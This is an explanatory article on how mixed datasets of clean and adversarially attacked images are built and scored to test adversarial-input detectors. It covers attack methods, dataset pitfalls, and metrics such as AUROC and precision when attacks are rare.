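# Testing adversarial-input detectors on mixed sets of attacked and clean images

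## Adversarial images and the detectors built to catch them

An adversarial-input detector protects a vision model by scoring each incoming image for how likely it is that someone has altered it to make the model fail. Researchers usually test a detector on a mixed dataset. They take ordinary photographs, run known attacks on copies of them, label the originals "normal" and the copies "attacked", and measure how well the detector separates the two groups. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends on which attacks the dataset includes, and a real attacker can use a different one. The main question about the method is how well its results carry over to other attacks, and answering it requires some knowledge of what attacks do to an image and what detectors look for.

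The target model is the model the attacker wants to fool. In most of this research it is an image classifier, a neural network that scores each class on a fixed list (truck, ship, frog and so on) and outputs the highest-scoring class. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that modifying an image too slightly for a person to notice could change that output. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an image an adversarial example if it is close to a natural image but the classifier assigns it a different class. An attack is targeted if it has to produce one particular class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

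That definition requires the model to make a mistake, but attacks do not always cause one. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran a standard one-step attack on handwritten digits, and it fooled their model on 46% of them. An attacked image is therefore any image that an attack has altered, whether or not it fooled the model. A successful attack is an attacked image on which the target model gives a wrong output, and a clean image is one that no attack has altered.

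### Norms and budgets

A computer stores each pixel of a grey image as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel as three such numbers. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the clean image x from the attacked image x' leaves a list of changes, δ = x' − x, with one entry per value. A norm turns that list into a single size:

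‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the L2 norm, or straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates the sum, which gives the L-infinity norm, the size of the largest change to any single value. Some attacks use L0, the number of pixels that differ.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make in the chosen norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, let the attacker use any valid image within distance ε of the original. A budget means little unless its norm is given, because the same change has a different size in each norm. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 is a change of 0.031 in L-infinity, about 1.7 in L2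 and about 96 in L1.

The size of a small budget also depends on the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an L-infinity budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, for handwritten digits, on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them. The same paper used 0.007 for a photograph. A common recent choice is 8/255, which *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used for five of its seven attacks. All of these budgets are rough substitutes for "a person would not notice". In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and declined to say which is best.

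### How the attacks work

The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct class y. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value increases slightly. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

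For example, an attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale might change three grey pixels with values 51, 128 and 252, where the gradient is +0.002, −0.4 and +0.03. Moving each pixel by 8 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives 59, 120 and 260, but the last value is capped at 255. The changes are therefore +8, −8 and +3, which come to 8 in L-infinity, 19 in L1 and about 11.7 in L2. The first pixel moves as far as the second although its gradient is 200 times smaller. This is inefficient if the aim is a small total change, but it uses no more of an L-infinity budget, which limits only the largest change to any pixel.

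Changing three pixels would rarely change a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small changes across a whole image can. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, FGSM can shift that sum by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly and found the opposite of what it predicts. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and there was more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The reason FGSM works is therefore less settled than the formula suggests.

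Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and, whenever the image leaves the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, unlike the otherwise similar basic iterative method (BIM). PGD maximises the loss and needs the model's gradients. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

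Croce and Hein later showed that this was too optimistic about PGD as people ran it in practice. A fixed step size, or a loss whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident, can make the attack fail on a model that is easy to fool. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that maximise different losses and adjust their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack needs only the model's class scores, while the other three need full access to the model. For all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported.

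Square Attack is meant for cases where gradients are missing or misleading. The L-infinity version in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding thin vertical stripes of strength ε to the image, then tries changing square patches at random positions. It keeps a change only if it shrinks the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The attacker can only send images to the model and read the class scores, which is called black-box access, as opposed to white-box access to the weights and gradients.

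Two other standard attacks have no budget to fill. They look for the smallest change that succeeds. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the class really changes. It needs gradients, aims for the smallest L2 change and comes with no guarantee of finding it. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also needs full access. In its L2 form it minimises

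‖x' − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x')

where ℓ is a penalty that stays positive until the attacker's chosen class has the highest score. A search over the constant c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer. An extra setting, κ, makes the attack push on past the boundary until the model is confidently wrong, at the price of a larger change.

These differences leave very different marks on the image. Xu and colleagues measured them on 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes:

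| Attack | Fooled the model | L-infinity | L2 | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| BIM | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 98% | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| CW, L2 version | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 10.4 |
| CW, L0 version | 100% | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 367 |

FGSM adds a faint, nearly uniform disturbance to the whole image. The L0 version of CW leaves 98% of the pixels unchanged and changes some of the others by up to 65% of the brightness range. A detector that looks for one of these patterns may miss the other. The last column also matters because the amount it lists is needed for every image, which adds up when assembling a large dataset.

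All of these algorithms work digitally, by editing stored pixel values, so the attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model. An attacker could also physically alter an object in the scene, for example by putting a printed sticker on a road sign, or interfere with the camera, for example by shining a light into the lens. Digital and physical attacks overlap a little. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which digitally attacked images still fooled a model after being printed and photographed with a phone. But an attacker using a sticker cannot set individual pixel values, and distance, angle and weather affect what reaches the sensor. The sticker may also change its patch of the image by any amount, so a budget of 8/255 does not describe the attack. There is no clean version of the same photograph for comparison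 unless someone also photographs the scene without the sticker under the same conditions.

### Two families of detector

Detecting an attacked image is useful even when nobody can recover the right answer. Metzen and colleagues had partly autonomous systems in mind, where a detector could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. Xu and colleagues add that the operator of an online service could use a detector to spot and exclude clients that keep sending attacked images.

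Reviews of the field, including *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) and *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), classify detectors by their training data. Supervised detectors learn from both clean and attacked images, while unsupervised detectors learn what clean images look like and flag images that differ.

Metzen and colleagues built a supervised detector. They first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then ran one attack on every training image and labeled the clean images zero and their attacked copies one. They froze the classifier's weights, so its answers on clean images stayed the same, and attached a small second network to one of its middle layers. They trained this second network to estimate the probability that an image is attacked from the classifier's activations at that layer.

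The weakness of this approach is that the second network learns whatever separates the attacked images in its training set from the clean ones, and a single algorithm generated all the attacked images. Xu and colleagues objected that such detectors need many attacked images and tend to overfit the attacks that produced them. Metzen and colleagues, however, found that such detectors generalized somewhat to similar and weaker attacks.

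Xu and colleagues' method, feature squeezing, needs no attacked images for training. The target model classifies the image twice, once as it arrived and once after a simple operation removes fine detail. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image. Suppose the model gives "truck" a score of 0.90 on the original and 0.15 on a copy with slightly reduced colour depth. A drop that large is suspicious because the model should still recognise a real truck after such a small change.

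Squeezing can be done by reducing the number of brightness levels. An image is reduced from 8 bits to 4 by multiplying each value on the 0-to-1 scale by 15, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 15 again. On the 0–255 scale, this leaves 16 levels, 17 apart. The three clean pixels from the FGSM example (51, 128, 252) become 51, 136 and 255, and their attacked versions (59, 120, 255) become 51, 119 and 255. This removes the attack's changes to the first and third pixels, but the change to the second grows from 8 to 17 because the two values fell on either side of a rounding boundary. Even though squeezing doesn't remove every change, it disrupts the attacker's precisely tuned pattern, which is often enough to make the attack fail.

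How often squeezing restores the correct class depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to 4 bits restored the correct class for 84% of images from the L2 version of CW but only 7% from the L0 version, whose few large changes survive rounding. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored 88% of the L0 images but reduced accuracy on clean images more than rounding did. Xu and colleagues therefore combined several squeezers in one detector.

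That choice shows how knowledge of attacks can enter a detector that never trains on them. The same happened with a much newer detector by Krakover and colleagues. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, to measure how closely an image matches ten captions such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector needs no access to the target model, and its scoring rule is fitted to only 200 clean images. But attacks still influenced its design, because Krakover and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten similarities and kept the one that detected attacks best.

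### What the attacker knows

White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the target model. Knowledge of the detector is a separate matter, as Aldahdooh and colleagues' review makes explicit, and an attacker may have every weight of the model while having no idea that a detector exists. Carlini and Wagner, in their 2017 paper, distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the target model alone.
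- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well and can run any candidate image through it.

The last two attackers are aware of the detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge can add the detector's output to the quantity the attack optimises and search for an image that fools both networks at once. An attacker with limited knowledge trains a stand-in detector on similar data, finds images that fool it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool another.

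Carlini and Wagner use the levels to order their tests. A detector that fails against an unaware attacker has failed, and the harder tests add little. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails, a limited-knowledge one should fail too, since that attacker knows less. Krakover and colleagues' seven attacks, six of them mostly or wholly white-box, are all at the first level because each algorithm optimised its images against a classifier, with no term for the detector.

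## How a mixed dataset is built

Building a mixed dataset takes about eight steps, from choosing the photographs to splitting the finished images into training and test sets. Most steps allow more than one reasonable choice, and these choices can raise or lower the same detector's score. Most of these effects can be understood from the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean images that it flags.

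### Source images and target model

Researchers usually start with the official test images of a public collection, such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The target model may respond differently to images it was trained on than to new ones, so a detector that uses those responses is better trained on new images. In *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022) took all the images for training and testing their detector from the 10,000 test images. Metzen and colleagues instead trained theirs on attacked training images, which gave them five times as many to work with.

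The choice of image collection can greatly affect a detector's results. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tested detectors for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. The study set each detector's threshold to flag about 2% of clean images from one collection, then ran the detector on another. One simple detector compared the model's internal response to an image with its average responses to clean and to attacked images. When this detector was set up on medical images and tested on natural photographs, it flagged every attacked image under two of the three attacks, but it also flagged every clean image.

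The study's own detector did better. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a small number of active features, and counts how many attack-related features an image activates. But a single-layer version moved from natural photographs to medical images still flagged about 41 of 100 clean images in the worst case. A version combining three layers flagged about 13. An FPR measured on one collection is therefore weak evidence of the FPR on another. These results also show the risk of taking clean images from one collection and attacked images from another, because a detector could then separate them by subject matter.

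The next step is to choose the target model, since whether an attack succeeds depends on the network. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, trained 1,025 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. FGSM with a budget of 3/255 fooled that network on 78.87% of images, but the same attacked images fooled the other networks only 38.31% of the time on average. If a builder replaced the target with another of these networks, the same dataset would contain, on average, about half as many successful attacks.

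Most builders then drop the clean images that the target model already misclassifies, because even an unaltered copy of one would count as a successful attack. If the model is 94% accurate on 10,000 test images, 9,400 remain. Steinberg and Munro's target was 91.95% accurate, which left them 9,195 images. The loss is larger with a less accurate model. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that were 83.26% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 72.10% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, so this step removed 17% and 28% of their test images. Osakabe and colleagues, however, used all 10,000 images, including the roughly 480 that their model misclassified.

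Dropping these images probably makes detectors that rely on the model's output look better than they are. A model is often unsure about the images it gets wrong, and feature squeezing, for example, flags images whose output is unstable. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the 9,400 correctly classified images and 30% of the other 600. Its FPR is 5% if the builder drops the 600 and 6.5% if the builder keeps them. The 5% and 30% are invented, and the real effect would have to be measured for each detector. A camera in use will deliver images that the model gets wrong, and the detector has to score those too.

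### Attacks and settings

The choice of attacks can determine whether a detector looks excellent or barely better than guessing. Harder and colleagues' simpler detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns, then measures the strength of each. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it reached 99.7% on FGSM and about 98% on BIM and PGD, but only 60.9% on DeepFool and 56.1% on CW. They trained a separate version for each attack, so the low scores aren't due to attacks missing from the training data. The average over all five attacks is about 82%, but a dataset with only the first three would have made the problem look nearly solved.

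The attack budget also affects the detection rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues retested a detector based on natural scene statistics, which are regularities in how neighbouring pixels vary in ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 it caught 57% of successful PGD images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 93% at 16/255, with an FPR of 6.6% in both cases. Harder and colleagues plotted the relationship for their own detector. At very small budgets the attacks rarely succeed and are hard to detect, and at a budget close to 1 the damage to the image is obvious. They chose 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

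In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) allowed changes of up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, almost ten times 8/255. Their detector records which parts of the target model an image activates and how those parts connect, then classifies the resulting graph. They describe the large budget as a stress test of whether attacked images remain separable from clean ones. The budget makes the test hard for the target model but may make it easier for the detector, because larger changes usually leave more to find. The reported accuracies of 96.75% to 99% on individual attacks should be read with that in mind.

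Attacks have other settings besides the budget. Steinberg and Munro raised κ, the confidence setting of CW, from its default of 0 to 100, and the resulting images fooled even their other networks about 94% of the time. Osakabe and colleagues left it at 0. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) criticises tests of defences that ran existing attacks with unsuitable settings, such as too few iterations. Such weak attacks produce many failures in a mixed dataset, and a builder who deletes them also deletes most of the evidence that the attack was set up badly.

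After running the attacks, the builder has to convert the decimal values they produce back into the whole numbers of an ordinary image file. Xu and colleagues and Steinberg and Munro both rounded their attacked images to 256 levels. Rounding can undo an attack that makes only small changes. The DeepFool images that Xu and colleagues made from CIFAR-10 had an average L2 change of 0.235, or about one brightness level per value when spread over 3,072 values. Rounding can move each value by up to half a level, so it makes sense to wait until after rounding to check whether an attack succeeded.

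### Keeping or dropping failed attacks

If the attack in the example succeeds on 90% of the 9,400 images, there are 8,460 successes and 940 failures, which are images that the attack altered but the model still classifies correctly. A detector that flags every success and no failure has a TPR of 100% (8,460 out of 8,460) if the builder drops the failures, but 90% (8,460 out of 9,400) if the builder keeps them with the label "attacked".

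Xu and colleagues measured how closely a real detector follows this pattern. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images, their best feature-squeezing detector for CIFAR-10 caught 84.53% of successful attacks but only 22.22% of failed ones. The rates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were 98.15% and 20%. Feature squeezing has little to detect when an attack has not changed the model's output. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector in the example would have a TPR of 84.5% if failed attacks were excluded and 78.3% if they were included.

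The size of the gap depends on how many attacks fail. When Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with another detector, MagNet, at stricter thresholds, feature squeezing caught 78.75% of the successful attacks on MNIST but 69.08% of all attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 61.88% and 60.87%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 because far fewer attacks had failed. The model classified only 2.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 13% on MNIST.

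Keeping failed attacks in the dataset may even change which detector scores higher. Osakabe and colleagues detect attacks by comparing the outputs of an ordinary classifier with those of one trained to resist attacks, expecting the two to disagree on attacked images. FGSM was weak in their test, and the ordinary classifier was still right on 55.7% of FGSM images. On these images their detector had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.994 for an older detector by Lee and colleagues. On PGD images, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 10%, the new detector scored 1.000 and the older one 0.983. Osakabe and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to the weakness of the attack, which is plausible because two classifiers that are both right agree. They did not report separate scores for the successful FGSM images, which would have tested this explanation.

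Dropping attacked images that failed to fool the model also has a drawback, because each attack leaves a different set of photographs. Steinberg and Munro kept all their attacked images. If they had dropped the failures, about 7,250 of the 9,195 would have remained for FGSM and about 9,190 for CW. The FGSM set would have lost the photographs on which the model was hardest to fool, so a difference between the detector's scores on the two attacks could come partly from the photographs.

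Papers differ on whether to include attacked images that fail to fool the classifier. Harder and colleagues kept only successful attacks and their originals, and Granese and colleagues also discard failed attacks. Xu and colleagues reported successes and failures separately, so readers can work out the score with or without the failures. They left failures out of their AUROC because it is unclear what a detector should output for them, which depends on what the label is supposed to mean.

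### Balance and splitting

If every clean image has one attacked copy, the two classes are equal in size. With several attacked copies per image, the attacked class is larger unless the builder adds clean images or leaves out some attacked ones. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) used six attacked versions of each of 1,000 images and balanced them with 6,000 clean test images, so most of the clean images had no attacked counterpart.

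At a fixed threshold, the balance between attacked and clean images affects accuracy but not TPR or FPR, which each describe only one class. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% is 92.5% accurate on equal classes and 90.7% accurate with six attacked images for every clean one. The threshold in the 2017 paper was the one with the highest accuracy on the training images, so changing the class sizes can shift it. In their fuller study, Xu and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold on clean images alone, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it.

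The last step divides the images into a training part for fitting the detector, a tuning part for choosing its threshold and other settings, and a test part for the final score. Skipping the tuning part makes the score somewhat optimistic. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one with the best detection results across all attacks, so they chose and evaluated the detector using the same results. The sparse-autoencoder study avoided this problem for the threshold by setting aside 100 clean images just to choose it, but with a target false-positive rate of 2%, the threshold depends on only two of those images.

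A high score means less when the test set is small. NeuroTrace used 200 clean and 200 attacked images for its tests on single attacks. In its tests of transfer between white-box and black-box attacks, the true-positive rates move in steps of 3.33 percentage points, which suggests about 30 images per class. At 95% confidence, a detector that catches all 30 of 30 attacked images could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, compared with 1.5% for one that catches 200 of 200.

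### Published recipes compared

The methods below differ at nearly every step. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) trained a natural-scene-statistics detector on 1,000 clean images and their PGD versions, then tested it on FGSM, PGD and CW images. The table lists the number of clean images first and attacked images second, with perturbation budgets in the L-infinity norm.

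| Study | Training | Test | Failed attacks | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kherchouche and colleagues | 1,000 + 1,000 | equal classes | dropped from the test | 0.03 |
| Harder and colleagues | about 6,400 + 6,400, including tuning | about 1,600 + 1,600 | dropped | 0.03 |
| Steinberg and Munro | 90% of the pairs | 10% of the pairs | kept | 3/255 |
| Osakabe and colleagues | 8,000 + 8,000 | 2,000 + 2,000 | kept | 8/255 |
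| Ben Hmida and Khan | 800 + 800 per attack | 200 + 200 per attack | not stated | up to 0.3 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | 800 + 100, and 100 clean for the threshold | 100 + 100 | not stated | not stated |

Because of these differences, even two scores of 97% from different rows cannot be compared. For example, Kherchouche and colleagues reported that the natural-scene-statistics detector caught 100% of successful FGSM, PGD and CW images on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of 2%. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' retest, a detector with the same 18 features caught 57% of the PGD images at nearly the same budget and 27% of the CW images. Hamidouche and Fezza worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

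The two tests differed in several ways. The retest used a different target model and a detector trained on PGD images with six budgets from about 8/255 up to 0.5, so most of the training examples had much larger changes than the images the detector later missed. The retest's CW images came from the L-infinity version of the attack with confidence set to zero, while Kherchouche and colleagues describe CW settings of 20 and 50. Any of these differences could account for some of the drop, and the published results do not isolate their effects.

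### Shortcuts a detector can learn

A detector trained on labelled images learns whatever separates the attacked images from the clean ones, including differences that the builder introduced by accident. Some of these differences would not exist outside the dataset, so the detector would score worse there.

Information can leak from the training part to the test part when a split separates versions of the same photograph. Suppose the builder shuffles all the images individually and puts 80% of them in the training part. For any attacked image in the test part, there is then an 80% chance that the detector trained on its clean original. This leakage could lower the detector's score or raise it, though people usually assume it raises it. A detector that memorised photographs would wrongly label the attacked copy "normal", because it had learned that label from the original. The risk of an inflated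 score is clearer when a dataset has many attacked versions of each photograph. A detector that memorised a certain truck under five attacks could then flag the sixth version because of the truck.

Steinberg and Munro kept each original and its attacked copy on the same side of the split. Ben Hmida and Khan split by input, expressly to prevent leakage, and Osakabe and colleagues generated their test attacks from 2,000 images that they had not used in training. None of them measured what happens without the precaution, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues is weak evidence that overlap does not guarantee a high score. They write that they trained the natural-scene-statistics detector on the whole test set, so its training data seems to have included the photographs on which it then did poorly.

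Unrounded pixel values could give the detector a much simpler shortcut. An FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 moves a value by 7.65 levels on the 0–255 scale, for example from 128 to 135.65. If the builder doesn't round such values, the detector can separate the classes perfectly by checking for fractions, which disappear when someone saves the image as an ordinary file. A budget of 8/255 would hide the problem for FGSM, because it moves values by exactly 8 levels, but CW and DeepFool would still leave fractions.

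None of these studies directly measured whether a detector used this shortcut. Harder and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 and list no rounding step, but their detector's AUROC of 99.7% on FGSM images probably did not come from detecting fractional pixel values. DeepFool and CW images contain fractions too, and the same kind of detector did little better than guessing on those.

File formats raise a similar concern. Many photographs are JPEG files, whose compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces. If a builder attacks such photographs and saves the results in an uncompressed format, a detector might learn to recognise how each file was saved. This too is only reasoning, but there is evidence that compression changes attacked images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studied a related task,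 in which attacks are designed to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. Light JPEG compression made the detectors slightly more accurate under attack because it damaged the perturbations, but heavier compression cancelled the benefit. So the format can affect both how strong an attack is and how easy it is to recognise. The builder can avoid both problems by saving clean and attacked images in the same way, then checking again which attacks succeed.

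A detector can also learn to flag noise in general. For two of the detectors they retested, Aldahdooh and colleagues followed training recipes that guard against this by adding random noise to clean images and labelling the noisy copies as clean. The noise matched the attack's changes in size. The natural-scene-statistics detector was not trained this way, and it flagged about 22% of clean images on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to noisy photographs in the collection and suggest training on noisy images labelled as clean, but they did not test whether that would lower the rate.

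Finally, attack settings left at a library's defaults give all the attacked images a common signature. Harder and colleagues used the defaults of Foolbox, a widely used attack library, except that they limited CW to 1,000 steps to save time. With one fixed budget, FGSM changes almost every value in every attacked image by the same amount, and a detector can learn that amount. The rise from 57% to 93% when the PGD budget doubled is evidence that performance depends on such settings. Establishing whether defaults in particular are to blame would require comparing one detector on default and varied settings.

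*HAWKEYE* (2019) makes a similar objection to feature squeezing, which never trains on attacked images. It argues that the method needs a threshold aimed at a particular perturbation size. Xu and colleagues actually set their threshold using only clean images, though the attack settings influenced which squeezers they chose.

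## Scores, thresholds and the rarity of real attacks

Whoever runs a detector has to choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Most metrics describe the detector at a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them. The differences are easiest to see in a small test. Suppose a detector scores 20 attacked and 20 clean images as follows:

| Score | Attacked images | Clean images |
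|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags every image that scores 0.7 or more. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Clean | 1 false positive (FP) | 19 true negatives (TN) |

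The TPR, also called recall, is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the FPR is 1 out of 20, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are attacked, here 16 out of 17, or 94.1%. Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector labels correctly, here 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

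It is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. In the example it is 300 / 395.5, or 0.76.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. As the threshold in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the FPR rises from 0% to 5%, 20%, 40% and 100%, and the TPR rises from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of pairs of one attacked and one clean image in which the attacked image scores higher, counting each tie as half. The example has 400 such pairs. The attacked image scores higher in 360 and ties in 26, so the AUROC is (360 + 13) / 400, or about 93%.

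Many papers also report a single point on the curve. In the example, the TPR is 80% at 5% FPR, and the FPR is 40% at 95% TPR. So a detector with an AUROC of 93% can still flag 40% of clean images when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks.

### When attacks are rare

Half the images in this example are attacked, as in most mixed datasets. Precision, unlike TPR and FPR, depends on that balance. If a share p of all images is attacked, then

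precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The table applies this to a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%:

| Share of images attacked | Accuracy | Precision | False alarms per attack caught | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 16% | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.19% | 526 | 0.04 |

If one image in 10,000 is attacked, a million images include 100 attacked ones. The detector catches 95 of them, but it also flags 49,995 clean images. This attack rate is only an illustration, and attacks on a real camera may be much rarer.

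Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms if most were false.

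The problem is still common. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used at least some unsuitable performance measures. For rare events they recommend precision and recall, or MCC if the dataset makes attacks look more common than they are. However, MCC also depends on the share of attacked images, so it does not solve the problem for a balanced detector test, which gives a reassuring 0.90 in the table. Reporting the expected precision at several assumed attack rates would be more useful.

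A balanced dataset is also usually too small to measure the low FPRs needed when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the TPR is 95%, the FPR must be about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. A test with 2,000 clean images can't show that the FPR is that low. Even if the detector flags none of them, its true FPR could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, about 16 times the required rate.

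*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) used 100,000 clean ImageNet photographs, enough to measure much lower false-alarm rates. Its detector averages three scores computed from CLIP's internal activity and raises an alarm only if a separate classifier agrees. It flagged 27 of the clean photographs and caught 99.97% of successful attacks by a 40-step version of PGD. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, about 27% of the detector's alarms would be real.

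Other detectors did much worse at such low FPRs. Feature squeezing had caught about 85% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of about 5%, but in Wan and Yang's test it caught only 21% at an FPR of 0.08%. The images, target model and attacks differed too, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole drop. All the attacks in this test targeted only the model, and an attacker who also tried to evade the detector might do better against any of the detectors.

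The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, calculated the combined accuracy of a target model and detector. They counted a clean image as handled correctly if the model classified it correctly and the detector did not flag it. An attacked image counted if the model classified it correctly or the detector flagged it. Of the settings tested, an FPR of 10% gave the highest accuracy, 90.9%, when half the images were attacked with FGSM. When only 1% were attacked, an FPR of 1% was best, at 91.6%.

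By the same arithmetic, the target model would reach about 91.8% with no detector at all if 1% of images were attacked. The detector would reject more correct classifications than it prevented wrong ones. This calculation treats a rejected clean image as equal to a missed attack. In a car, the two are rarely equally serious, and safety-weighted metrics can count them differently.

### Frames from a camera

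A camera running at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If the detector judges every frame alone, an FPR of 5% means about 3,600 false alarms an hour, and even the 0.027% that Wan and Yang measured would mean about 19. *AV-FABLE* (2026), a study of manipulated videos, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent decisions as 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the FPR of each decision. At an FPR of 5%, that chance is 64% for one second of video (20 frames).

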